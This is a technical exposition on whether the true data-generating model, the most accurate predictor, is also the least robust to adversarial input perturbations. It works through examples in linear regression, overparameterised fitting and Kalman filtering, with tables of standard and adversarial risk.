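# The data-generating model and the adversarially robust predictor: is the most accurate model the least robust?

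## The true model, the most accurate predictor and the most robust predictor

Adversarial robustness is a predictor's ability to keep its errors small when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Most research on it concerns trained neural networks, whose weaknesses may come from imperfect learning. The question also arises for the true model, which has nothing left to learn because it is built from the exact parameters of the random process assumed to have produced the data. No predictor has a smaller average error on unaltered inputs. It is less obvious how well the true model performs when an adversary can shift each input slightly, or whether the most accurate model could even be the least robust.

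### An image example

The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They altered a photograph of a panda to make GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, misclassify it. For every number in the image, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error. The network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the pictures. A person sees no difference between them. The step of 0.007 is roughly the smallest that an 8-bit image can record, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes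 that a standard 8-bit png file could not store the altered picture faithfully.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score to explain how tiny changes to an input can have a large effect. A linear score multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an adversary moves every input number by 0.007, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score changes by 0.007 times the sum of the absolute weights. For an image of 150,000 numbers, that is 1,050 times the average absolute weight. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its direction isn't fitted to the predictor, so the changes mostly cancel. If all weights are equally large, shifts with random signs typically move the score by less than three times the size of one weight.

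### Standard risk and adversarial risk

Write x for an input, y for the outcome that belongs to it and f for a predictor. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define the risk of a predictor as its expected loss over the distribution that produced the data. For numerical outcomes the usual loss is the squared error; for classes it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On unaltered inputs this gives the standard risk (SR):

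- regression: SR(f) = E[(y − f(x))²]
- classification: SR(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y)

Adversarial risk (AR) adds a shift δ, whose size may not exceed a perturbation budget r. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, put the worst shift inside the expectation, and the same construction works for classes:

- regression: AR(f) = E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of (y − f(x + δ))²]
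- classification: AR(f) = P(f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r)

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary picks a new shift for each input, knowing the predictor, the input and the outcome y. The outcome stays fixed under the shift, although some authors prefer definitions in which the correct label may change with it. Since the adversary may choose no shift, adversarial risk is never below standard risk. The two are equal at r = 0, and adversarial risk never falls as r grows.

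The meaning of a budget depends on the norm, the rule ‖·‖ that measures the size of a shift. The panda example uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number. If all 150,000 numbers move by 0.007, the maximum norm of the shift is 0.007, but its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, is about 2.7. A Euclidean budget of 0.007 would therefore permit a far weaker attack. For a linear predictor, the dual norm of the weights gives the largest change in the prediction per unit of shift. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) note in *Robust Linear Regression* that the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute weights, and that the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

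Papers on regression also differ in how they treat label noise, the part of the outcome that the input does not determine. Javanmard and colleagues compare predictions with the noisy outcome, while Scetbon and Dohmatob compare them with its noise-free part. Including the noise adds the same constant to every predictor's standard risk, but its effect on adversarial risk depends on the predictor, so the adversarial risks in the two papers are not interchangeable.

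### Two meanings of "generative model"

Several papers call the true model "the generative model". Scetbon and Dohmatob use the phrase for the vector of true coefficients in a linear regression, where each output is a randomly drawn input multiplied by these coefficients, plus noise. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, also use it for the source of the data, which they assume is a smooth function of hidden variables. Neither paper uses the phrase for a trained model.

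Elsewhere the phrase refers to a trained model. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) describes a generative classifier as one that models the distribution of the inputs given each label. To classify a picture, the classifier compares how probable the picture is under its model of cats, its model of dogs and so on, usually taking into account how common each class is. Most image classifiers don't model the inputs and learn only to separate the classes.

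A generative classifier with perfectly accurate densities would make the same choices as the true model. A trained one only approximates those densities, because it learns from a limited sample and uses a limited family of functions. Whether the most accurate model is the least robust is a question about the process that generated the data. Trained generative classifiers provide indirect evidence on it, because they show what happens when people try to model that process.

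### Why accuracy does not settle robustness

The argument that the true model minimises standard risk is short. For squared error, let m(x) be the average outcome among all cases with input x, which the true model supplies. Then for any predictor f,

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − f(x))²].

The first term on the right is label noise, which no predictor can remove. The second is never negative and is zero when f equals m. In classification, predicting the more probable class at each input minimizes the chance of error, and the rule that always does this is called the Bayes classifier.

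In both arguments, the best answer at each input x is chosen without considering the predictor's answers at nearby inputs. This step fails under attack, because the answer at a point then affects the error on every input that the adversary can move there. The best single answer for all those inputs depends on how common they are and how far apart they lie, and choosing the more probable class at x takes neither into account.

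An invented example shows how the most accurate and most robust predictors can differ. The input is a single number: 0 with class A in 45% of cases, 1 with class B in 5%, and 10 with class B in 50%. A rule that answers A below 0.5 and B above it makes no errors, so it is a Bayes classifier. But if an adversary can shift each input by up to 1, it can turn every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, and the rule errs in 50% of cases. If the cut moves from 0.5 to 5, the rule misclassifies only the inputs that start at 1, with or without the adversary, so its standard and adversarial risk are both 5%. No rule has a lower adversarial risk, because the adversary can move the inputs 0 and 1 to a common point, where any answer is wrong for one of them and therefore for at least 5% of cases.

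Adversarial risk is thus a separate objective with its own minimiser, which in classification is called the adversarial Bayes classifier. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) shows that one exists for attacks that add a shift to the input, but leaves open whether one exists for attacks that rescale or rotate the input. Finding one is harder than finding a Bayes classifier, because the label can no longer be chosen separately at each input.

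The same predictor can be both the most accurate and the most robust. In the invented case with a budget of 0.6, a cut at 0.7 makes no errors on unaltered inputs and has the lowest possible adversarial risk, again 5%. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) builds a regression problem with the same property by allowing only shifts that don't change the optimal prediction.

Neither minimiser has to be unique. At a budget of 0.6, the cuts at 0.7 and 5 have the same adversarial risk, but their standard risks are 0 and 5%. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives similar examples and suggests that choosing carefully among equally robust classifiers could reduce the conflict between robustness and accuracy. The most accurate rules can also tie. No data lie between 0 and 1, so the cuts at 0.5 and 0.7 are equally accurate, but at this budget the cut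 at 0.5 has an adversarial risk of 50%.

That gap in the data matters for images because a camera would usually not have produced an altered photograph, so the distribution of photographs may not determine its class. Petersen and Zech therefore distinguish the Bayes classifier from a "ground-truth classifier", which represents how a person would label any picture, including altered ones. When every input has some chance of occurring, as with Gaussian data, the true distribution determines the most probable class everywhere except at exact ties.

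### The accuracy–robustness frontier

We can plot each predictor as a point on or above the diagonal of a chart, with standard risk on the horizontal axis and adversarial risk on the vertical. Many predictors are poor choices because another is at least as good on both risks and better on one. Removing them leaves the accuracy–robustness frontier, the lower-left edge of the cloud of points. The upper-left end of the frontier is an accuracy-optimal predictor. Moving right along the frontier reduces accuracy and increases robustness, ending at an optimal robust predictor. In the invented case with a budget of 1, the frontier has two points: the Bayes classifier at (0%, 50%) and the rule with its cut at 5 at (5%, 5%).

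For linear regression, Javanmard and colleagues trace the whole tradeoff curve between standard risk (SR) and adversarial risk (AR) by minimising λ·SR + AR for different weights λ ≥ 0. This works because both risks are convex functions of the coefficients. At λ = 0 the solution minimises adversarial risk alone, and as λ grows it approaches the minimiser of standard risk. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) finds the same endpoint for an adversary who distorts the data distribution as a whole.

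A small step of size h away from a smooth minimum of standard risk raises that risk by an amount of order h². If adversarial risk decreases in the direction of that step, the step lowers it by an amount of order h. In that case, the first gains in robustness at the accurate end of the curve reduce accuracy only slightly, and later gains of the same size reduce it more.

### Three readings of the claim

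The statement that the most accurate model is the least robust can mean at least three things:

- (a) The true model is not optimal under attack: some other predictor has lower adversarial risk.
- (b) The true model has the highest adversarial risk of all predictors on the accuracy–robustness frontier.
- (c) The true model is the least robust of all reasonable predictors.

Reading (a) is a substantive claim about a particular distribution, norm and budget. In the invented case, it is true at a budget of 1, but at 0.6 its truth depends on which of the equally accurate rules we take as the true model's predictor.

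Reading (b) holds by construction wherever the two optima differ, although it sounds like the stronger claim. Suppose some predictor g on the frontier had a higher adversarial risk than the accuracy-optimal predictor. Its standard risk could not be lower, because the accuracy-optimal predictor has the lowest possible standard risk. So g would be worse on adversarial risk and no better on standard risk, and would not be on the frontier. (If several predictors tie for the highest accuracy, the argument applies to the most robust of them, since only those are on the frontier.) The same proof works for any two objectives, so (b) carries almost no information about robustness. It is more useful to know how far adversarial risk falls along the frontier and how much accuracy is lost as it falls.

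Reading (c) can hold only for a restricted set of predictors. Multiplying all the coefficients of the true linear model by a number c raises the standard risk by (c − 1)² times the true model's average squared prediction, which has no upper limit as c grows. Adversarial risk is at least as large as standard risk, so it has no upper limit either, and no linear model is the least robust. Classification error cannot exceed 100%, but a less accurate classifier can still be less robust than the most accurate one. In the invented case with a budget of 1, a rule that always answers A errs 55% of the time under attack, compared with 50% for the Bayes classifier.

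It is fair to exclude such predictors as unreasonable, but doing so requires defining the set of reasonable ones. That set could be the models that a training method passes through on its way to the true coefficients, or the networks that reach a certain accuracy, and whether the most accurate model is the least robust may depend on the set chosen.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Exact calculations bear most directly on reading (a). In linear regression, in state estimation (inferring the hidden state of a moving system from noisy measurements) and in classification with known distributions, one can write down the true model, find the optimal robust predictor or bound its risk, and measure the gap between them. The results are only as precise as the assumptions, and they may not apply to photographs. General limits, such as those Fawzi and colleagues derive, apply to every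 classifier. They can show that no classifier can be highly robust on a given data source, but they do not rank classifiers by robustness.

Simulations with a known data-generating model also include the effects of finite samples and ordinary training, and they let researchers compare trained predictors directly with the true one. For complicated predictors, however, researchers usually estimate adversarial risk by searching for harmful shifts. If the search misses the worst shifts, the predictor looks more robust than it is.

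With real images, this difficulty remains, and nobody has the true model. A generative classifier may fail under attack because it approximates the data poorly, not because of the process that produced them. Its success would not show that the true model is robust either, since an approximation can be more robust than the model it approximates.

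## Linear regression: when the true coefficients stop being the robust choice

In linear regression, the true model's adversarial risk has an exact formula, so we can find the budget at which another predictor starts to have lower adversarial risk. Suppose the input x is a list of numbers with a Gaussian distribution around zero. Its covariance matrix Σ describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The outcome is x·w0, the sum of the inputs weighted by the true coefficients w0, plus any label noise. A rival linear predictor predicts x·w, with different weights w.

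### The adversarial risk of a linear predictor

Leave label noise out for now and compare each prediction with x·w0. On an unaltered input, the predictor w makes the error e = x·w − x·w0. A budget of r lets the adversary change the prediction by up to r‖w‖\* in either direction, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. The adversary pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so the worst squared error is

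(|e| + r‖w‖\*)² = e² + 2r‖w‖\*·|e| + r²‖w‖\*².

Adversarial risk is the average of this over all inputs. Because the inputs are Gaussian, e is Gaussian as well. Its standard deviation is √((w − w0)ᵀΣ(w − w0)), which Scetbon and Dohmatob abbreviate to ‖w − w0‖_Σ. The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Hence

AR(w) = ‖w − w0‖_Σ² + r²‖w‖\*² + 2√(2/π)·r·‖w‖\*·‖w − w0‖_Σ.

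The first term is the standard risk, which is zero at w0. The second depends only on the size of the weights and is zero when they are all zero. The cross term appears because the adversary can amplify errors that the predictor already makes.

The true model's adversarial risk is r²‖w0‖\*², because only the second term remains. A predictor that always outputs zero keeps only the first term, so its risk is ‖w0‖_Σ², the variance of the noise-free outcome, at every budget r. The true model's risk grows with r², so it exceeds the zero predictor's risk when r is large enough.

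### Where the true coefficients stop being optimal

The cross term keeps the true model optimal for a while. Take a Euclidean attack, for which the dual norm is the ordinary length ‖w‖, and move a small step h away from the true coefficients in some direction v, so that w = w0 − h·v. The standard risk rises only by an amount of order h². The second term falls by about 2r²h·(v·w0). But the cross term, which is zero at w0, rises by about 2√(2/π)·rh·‖w0‖·‖v‖_Σ. Both of these changes are proportional to h, so the step lowers adversarial risk only if

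r·(v·w0) > √(2/π)·‖w0‖·‖v‖_Σ.

The direction that satisfies this most easily is v = Σ⁻¹w0, for which v·w0 divided by ‖v‖_Σ equals ‖w0‖_Σ⁻¹, short for √(w0ᵀΣ⁻¹w0). No small step helps, then, as long as

r ≤ √(2/π)·‖w0‖ / ‖w0‖_Σ⁻¹.

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, prove that this adversarial risk is convex in w, so if no small step from w0 lowers it, no large step does either. (The squared error is convex in w for every fixed shift, and taking maxima and averages preserves convexity, although Scetbon and Dohmatob describe the risk as non-convex.) The true coefficients therefore minimise both standard and adversarial risk up to the threshold, beyond which some other predictor is more robust.

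This contradicts the claim that the most accurate model is always less robust. Below the threshold, accuracy and robustness do not conflict, although the true model's adversarial risk is still above zero.

If all inputs are independent with variance 1, the threshold is about 0.80. A shift of that length can change the true model's prediction by 80% of the outcome's standard deviation, but it may be small relative to the input vector. With 10,000 such inputs, a typical input vector has a length of about 100, so the shift is less than 1% of that length.

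Xing and colleagues also find a second threshold, beyond which always predicting zero is optimal. With unit variances, this threshold is √(π/2), about 1.25. Between the two thresholds, the best predictor is a scaled-down copy of w0. At r = 1 it is exactly half of w0 and has an adversarial risk of 0.90‖w0‖², compared with ‖w0‖² for the true model. So with equal variances, the true model is only modestly worse than the best predictor until the attack is strong enough to ruin almost any linear prediction.

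### An example with two inputs

The disadvantage can be much larger when the variances differ. Take two independent inputs with variances 1 and 0.0001, true coefficients w0 = (1, 10), and a Euclidean budget of 0.1. The squared length of w0 is 101, so the true model's adversarial risk is 0.01 × 101 = 1.01. A model that always predicts zero has the same risk, because its risk is the variance of the noise-free outcome, 1² × 1 + 10² × 0.0001 = 1.01.

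| Predictor | Weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | (1, 10) | 0 | 1.01 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Half the true coefficients | (0.5, 5) | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| First input only | (1, 0) | 0.0100 | 0.0360 |
| Optimal robust predictor | (0.990, 0.099) | 0.0099 | 0.0356 |

Dropping the second input reduces the explained variance by 1% and the adversarial risk from 1.01 to 0.036. With w = (1, 0), the three terms of the formula are 0.01 for the standard risk, 0.01 for the weights and about 0.016 for the cross term. The exact optimum of Xing and colleagues has only slightly lower adversarial risk.

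The second input has a standard deviation of 0.01, so even with a weight of 10 it usually moves the prediction by only about 0.1. But the adversary's most harmful shift uses almost the whole budget on this input, moving it by about ten standard deviations and changing the prediction by about 1. Under a Euclidean budget, a shift of 0.1 counts the same in either input, even though anyone who knew the second input's normal range would find such a value suspicious.

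The true model is fragile in this example because it puts a large weight on an input that varies little. The threshold formula accounts for this with the norm ‖w0‖_Σ⁻¹, which divides each squared coefficient by the variance of its input. Here the norm is about 1,000, and the true model stops being optimal at r ≈ 0.008.

At r = 0.1, the true model's risk is 28 times the optimum. Scetbon and Dohmatob derive a general lower bound on this ratio, r²‖w0‖²/‖w0‖_Σ², by comparing the true model with the zero predictor. The bound is only 1 in this example, so it would not reveal the problem.

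### Label noise removes the safe range

Comparing predictions with the noisy outcome instead of x·w0 gives the error an additional Gaussian part with variance σ², and the adversarial risk becomes

AR(w) = σ² + ‖w − w0‖_Σ² + r²‖w‖\*² + 2√(2/π)·r·‖w‖\*·√(σ² + ‖w − w0‖_Σ²).

Javanmard and colleagues derive this for Euclidean attacks on unit-variance inputs, and Scetbon and Dohmatob later extend it to any norm and covariance matrix.

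Now multiply the true coefficients by 1 − h for a small h. The quantity under the square root changes only by an amount of order h², because σ² is already there. The dual norm falls by h‖w0‖\*, so adversarial risk falls by roughly

2h·(r²‖w0‖\*² + √(2/π)·rσ‖w0‖\*).

This is positive for every r above zero, so with label noise the true coefficients are never optimal under attack, whatever the norm. Noise gives even the true model errors of both signs, and a tiny departure from w0 barely changes their average size, whereas without noise the true model has no errors for the adversary to amplify until a departure creates some. Xing and colleagues remark that the risk measured against noisy outcomes has similar properties to the noise-free risk, but the lower threshold does not apply when there is noise.

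The true model can be very nearly optimal, even though it is never exactly so. With unit variances, σ = 1, ‖w0‖ = 1 and r = 0.1, the best predictor is about 0.917 times w0. Its adversarial risk is 1.162 and its standard risk is 1.007, compared with 1.170 and 1 for the true model. For small budgets, the possible gain shrinks roughly with the square of r. The gap is much larger in the two-input example, where adding noise with σ = 1 gives the true model an adversarial risk of 3.61, compared with 2.01 for the zero predictor and 1.18 for the predictor that uses only the first input.

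For unit variances and Euclidean attacks, every predictor on Javanmard and colleagues' accuracy–robustness frontier is a multiple of w0, with a factor between 1 and the value that minimises adversarial risk. They plot the case in which the noise and the signal have equal variance and r = 0.5. In units where both variances are 1, their formula gives these three points:

| Multiple of w0 | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
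|---|---|---|
| 1 (true model) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.74 (equal weight on both risks) | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| 0.52 (optimal robust predictor) | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Moving from 1 to 0.74 achieves roughly four fifths of the possible gain in robustness, with less than a third of the total loss in accuracy. Someone who cares about both risks would rarely choose either end of this frontier.

### Shrinkage, early stopping and their limits

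Xing and colleagues show that, under Euclidean attack without label noise, the optimal robust predictor is a ridge solution, w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw0, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty on large weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated, ridge shrinkage multiplies each true coefficient by v/(v + λ), where v is the variance of that input. In the two-input example, the optimal λ is 0.01. The first coefficient keeps 99% of its value and the second only 1%, so the penalty removes nearly all the weight that the adversary was exploiting.

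The optimal λ solves an equation that involves r, Σ and w0. In their follow-up paper, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that λ = r² always gives an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the best, and in the example it is exactly optimal. For other norms they replace the ridge penalty with r² times the squared dual norm. Giving up more accuracy than this predictor does can improve robustness by at most a constant factor. They call this loss of accuracy the "free lunch" threshold, and in the example it is about 1% of the explained variance.

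The ridge formula requires w0 and Σ, which are unknown in practice, so Xing and colleagues estimate both from data and then shrink the estimated coefficients. They also show that robust estimation is harder than ordinary estimation. Without label noise, ordinary regression can recover w0 exactly from a finite sample, but the robust target also depends on Σ, which can only be approximated from the sample. Additional unlabeled inputs help because they improve the estimate of Σ.

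Stopping training early also keeps weights small, because gradient descent on the standard risk usually starts from zero weights. Scetbon and Dohmatob study an idealised version with unlimited data and infinitely small steps. For uncorrelated inputs, the weight on an input at time t is its true coefficient multiplied by 1 − exp(−t × variance). Weights therefore approach their true coefficients faster on inputs with higher variance.

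In the two-input example, training reaches the weights (0.99, 0.005) at about t = 4.6, where the adversarial risk of 0.0358 is very close to the optimum. Training to convergence raises the risk to 1.01. For any Euclidean attack, the best stopping time gives an adversarial risk of at most 1.6862 times the optimum. The proof compares stopping at time t with a ridge penalty of 1/t, and the factor comes from how far the two kinds of shrinkage can differ. When all variances are equal, early stopping reaches the exact optimum.

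The guarantee fails for some Mahalanobis norms, which measure a shift after stretching some directions and compressing others. Scetbon and Dohmatob give an example with two unit-variance inputs and true coefficients (1/√m, 1). An adversary with budget r can move the first input by up to r√m but the second by only r/√m. As m grows, the optimal adversarial risk goes to zero, but the adversarial risk of gradient descent stays above a fixed positive level no matter when it is stopped.

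For m = 100 and r = 1, their case is the two-input example in different units. Dividing each input of the example by its standard deviation turns the coefficients into 1 and 0.1 and the largest possible shifts into 0.1 and 10, which matches their construction with the inputs in reverse order. The change of units affects neither the predictions nor the attack, so every predictor keeps its risk, but it does affect training. Both inputs now have variance 1, so both weights grow at the same rate and gradient descent passes only through multiples of the true coefficients. The best of these is the halved version in the first table, with an adversarial risk of 0.91 instead of 0.036. Early stopping relied on the difference in variance, which is removed by standardising the inputs, a routine step before training.

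Scetbon and Dohmatob restore the factor of 1.6862 by giving the inputs different learning rates that match the attack. Because suitable rates are hard to find for a general norm, they also propose a two-stage estimator that first estimates w0 and Σ, then minimises (‖w − w0‖_Σ + r‖w‖\*)². This is the noise-free adversarial risk with the constant √(2/π) replaced by 1, and it is between 1 and 2/(1 + √(2/π)) ≈ 1.1124 times the true risk. For any norm, the estimator's risk is therefore at most about 1.1124 times the optimum, plus an error from estimating w0 and Σ.

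The user still has to know the attacker's norm and budget. All these guarantees are also relative to the best linear predictor, so they offer little protection when even that predictor has high adversarial risk.

### Many small weights under maximum-norm attacks

Maximum-norm attacks can create this situation when the true coefficients w0 are dense, meaning that many of them are nonzero. The sum of their absolute values can then grow with the number of inputs even if the Euclidean length of w0 stays the same.

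Suppose k independent unit-variance inputs have equal coefficients and ‖w0‖ = 1, so each coefficient is 1/√k and their sum is √k. The true model's noise-free adversarial risk is r² under a Euclidean attack, however many inputs there are, and r²k under a maximum-norm attack. A maximum-norm attack that shifts each input by 1% of a standard deviation therefore produces a risk of 0.0001 with one input and 1 with 10,000 inputs, the latter being the same risk as always predicting zero.

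No other linear predictor does much better in this case. With 10,000 inputs, the true model remains optimal up to r ≈ 0.008, and at r = 0.01 the best alternative, half of w0, has a risk of 0.90. The information is spread so thinly over the inputs that choosing different weights cannot fix the problem.

The result changes when some coefficients are strong and others weak. Suppose one unit-variance input has a coefficient of 1 and 10,000 others have coefficients of 0.001. The weak inputs explain only 1% of the outcome's variance, but they raise the sum of the coefficients from 1 to 11. At r = 0.1, the true model's adversarial risk is 1.21, which is worse than always predicting zero. Shrinking all coefficients by the same factor can only reduce this to 0.97, while keeping just the strong input reduces it to 0.036.

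This is why uniform shrinkage, and therefore ordinary gradient descent on standardised inputs, can fail badly against maximum-norm attacks. For uncorrelated inputs, the second stage of Scetbon and Dohmatob's estimator uses soft-thresholding instead. It moves every coefficient towards zero, further for low-variance inputs, and sets to zero any coefficient that would otherwise change sign.

Some examples of growing vulnerability also depend on keeping the attack budget fixed while the inputs shrink. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, consider m inputs that are all noisy copies of the same outcome, each with a signal of size y/√m and noise variance 1/m. Giving every input the weight 1/√m yields a standard risk of 1/m, which goes to zero as m grows, while the adversarial risk under a fixed maximum-norm budget grows in proportion to m.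 However, each input's standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the fixed budget grows relative to the inputs. If the budget were always 10% of an input's standard deviation, the attack would move the prediction by about 0.14 at every m. In the earlier case with independent inputs, the variances stay at 1, so the growth comes from the number of coefficients alone.

### Models fitted to finite data

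All the predictors so far were built from the exact coefficients. A model fitted to a finite sample can also be fragile because it has learned the noise in its training outcomes. This matters most in overparameterised regression, where there are more weights than training examples and many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. A common choice is the minimum-norm fit, whose weight vector has the smallest Euclidean length.

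Ribeiro and Schön split the minimum-norm fit into a projection of the true coefficients w0, which is never longer than w0, and a part that comes from the noise. They also show that adversarial risk always lies between one and two times the sum of the standard risk and r²‖w‖\*², so the size of the fitted weights largely determines robustness once the standard risk is small. In one of their simulations, adding inputs beyond the number of training examples steadily lowers the standard risk and shortens the weight vector, which makes the fit more robust to Euclidean attacks. The sum of absolute weights does not fall in the same way, and the fit becomes more vulnerable to maximum-norm attacks.

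Even when the true model is robust to small Euclidean shifts, a model fitted to its data may not be. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies cases in which the length of the true coefficients stays bounded, which gives the true model this robustness. In "benign overfitting", the minimum-norm fit reproduces noisy training outcomes exactly, yet its excess standard risk goes to zero as the sample grows. The paper proves that the fit's adversarial risk nevertheless grows without limit for any fixed perturbation budget, provided the noise isn't too small.

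As in the two-input example, the fit is vulnerable because of weights that hardly affect predictions on ordinary inputs, but here those weights come from label noise rather than from the true coefficients. The fit absorbs the noise through many low-variance directions, which makes the weight vector very long. Hao and Zhang point out that without label noise, only the projection of the true coefficients remains and the fit stays robust. A ridge penalty does not fully solve the problem, because under additional conditions no single penalty makes both the standard and the adversarial risk small.

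Adversarial training, which Javanmard and colleagues analyse, gives different results. It chooses the weights that minimise the average worst-case error on the training examples. As the number of examples per weight grows, adversarial training reaches every point on their exact frontier. When there are fewer examples than weights, a small or moderate training budget also lowers the standard risk, because shrinking the weights limits how much noise the model fits. With ten examples per weight this benefit almost disappears, and larger training budgets make the model less accurate. So a model fitted to little data may gain both accuracy and robustness, even though the true model cannot become more accurate.

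Overfitting doesn't always ruin robustness either. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible standard and adversarial risks, as long as the perturbations are moderate. This result is compatible with Hao and Zhang's because it concerns a different loss and training method.

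A broader result, from Peng and Yang (2026) in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, covers every method that fits noisy numerical outcomes exactly. It assumes only that the true function is smooth and that the inputs spread fairly evenly over a cube. Exact fitting need not slow the rate at which error falls as data accumulate when there is no attack, but it unavoidably adds error under attack. The fitted function has to pass through every noisy training outcome, so the adversary can move a new input onto a nearby training point with large noise and cause an error about as large as that noise.

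The extra risk depends on how many training points lie within the perturbation radius r. This number is proportional to n·rᵈ for n examples and d inputs. When it is small, the extra risk is proportional to it. Once it exceeds a multiple of log n, the extra risk grows like log(n·rᵈ), because the largest noise value within the radius keeps increasing. A model that fits the training data exactly then becomes less robust as the sample grows, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". A method avoids this if it is allowed to miss the training outcomes by an amount of order √(log n).

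Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make a neural network optimally robust if it fits noisy outcomes this closely. How much this matters in practice depends on the number of inputs. With ten inputs and a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, the adversary can reach about one ten-millionth of the unit cube, so there would have to be about ten million training examples for one to be within reach on average. Peng and Yang also note that more dimensions can weaken the effect.

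Their simulations use a single input, where training points are close together. In one of them the true function is x³ − x, the noise variance is 0.5 and there are 80 training examples. The test loss compares predictions with the true function, and the figures are medians over 100 repetitions:

| Method | Loss without attack | Loss at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no exact fitting | 0.072 | 0.158 |
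| Local polynomial, close fit to every training outcome | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Minimum-norm neural network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first two methods are equally accurate on unaltered inputs, but the closer fit has three times the loss under attack. The true function would have zero loss without the attack and, judging from its slope, about 0.06 with it. In this simulation, the true function is therefore both the most accurate predictor and far more robust than any fitted one.

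## State estimation: the Kalman filter when the noise differs from the model

Regression treats each case separately. In state estimation the quantity to predict changes over time, and every estimate can draw on all earlier measurements. A navigation system, for example, may have to infer a vehicle's position and velocity, together called its state, from a series of inexact position readings. The standard model is linear:

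- x(t+1) = A·x(t) + w(t)
- y(t) = C·x(t) + v(t)

The matrix A describes how the state x evolves, and C describes how the measurements y depend on x. Process noise w disturbs the state, while measurement noise v disturbs only the measurements.

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960, predicts the next state from the last estimate and then corrects the prediction. The correction is the difference between the new measurement and the predicted one, multiplied by a gain K. The higher the gain, the more closely the estimate follows the measurements. The Kalman gain is calculated from A, C and the covariances of the two kinds of noise to minimise the mean squared error. *Optimally (Distributional-)Robust Kalman Filtering* (2010) notes that this filter is optimal among all linear filters. With Gaussian noise, no nonlinear filter does better, so the Kalman filter is the true model's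 predictor.

### When the measurement noise is larger than modelled

A camera that locates a vehicle accurately in clear weather may make larger errors in rain. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, study how much such a change harms filters with a constant gain. Let P(K) be the long-run mean squared error, summed over the components of the state, and R the covariance of the measurement noise. They define the sensitivity of a filter as

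S(K) = Tr[dP(K)/dR],

which is the rate at which the error grows when the noise variance of every sensor rises by the same amount. They then look for the gain that minimises S(K) while keeping P(K) below a chosen limit.

By their Theorem 3.5, the lowest achievable sensitivity falls strictly as this limit on error rises from the Kalman filter's error to that of a filter with zero gain. The Kalman filter is therefore the most sensitive filter on the frontier. The zero-gain filter, at the other end, has no sensitivity because it ignores the sensors.

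Part of this trade-off holds by construction, as it would for any two objectives. The theorem also shows that the decrease is strict, so the most accurate filter is never the least sensitive.

The proof also gives the gain of every filter on the frontier. Each filter minimises S(K) + λP(K) for some λ > 0, and dividing by λ shows that its gain is the Kalman gain for a measurement noise covariance of R + I/λ. A less sensitive filter is thus a Kalman filter for a noisier sensor. The extra term I/λ lowers the weight on the measurements, much as a ridge penalty shrinks regression coefficients.

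A scalar example shows the sizes involved. Let the state be a single number with A = 0.9 and C = 1, process noise of variance Q = 1 and measurement noise of variance R = 0.1. The error and sensitivity are then

- P(K) = [(1 − K)²Q + K²R] / [1 − 0.81(1 − K)²]
- S(K) = K² / [1 − 0.81(1 − K)²]

| Gain | Error under the model | Sensitivity | Error if R is 1 | Error if Q is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the sensor) | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 | 21.05 |
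| 0.7 | 0.150 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 0.915 (Kalman filter) | 0.091 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 1 (copies the sensor) | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each filter's error is linear in the real measurement noise R. The filter with gain 0.7 has a lower error than the Kalman filter once R exceeds about 0.29, nearly three times the modelled level, and is the best possible filter when R is about 0.57.

The Kalman filter is not the least robust filter, however, because copying the sensor is both less accurate and more sensitive. The last column also shows that the lower gain protects against only one kind of model error. If the process noise is larger than modelled, the filter with gain 0.7 does much worse than the Kalman filter because it adjusts too slowly to real changes in the state.

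Al Makdah and colleagues point out that their adversary differs from the usual one. It changes the covariance of the noise, and the sensitivity is an average over the new noise, whereas adversarial risk considers the worst shift of each input. Once the covariance has changed, the original Kalman filter no longer matches the process that produces the data, and a Kalman filter with the new covariance would be the most accurate. The theorem therefore concerns a model that was correct only until the noise changed.

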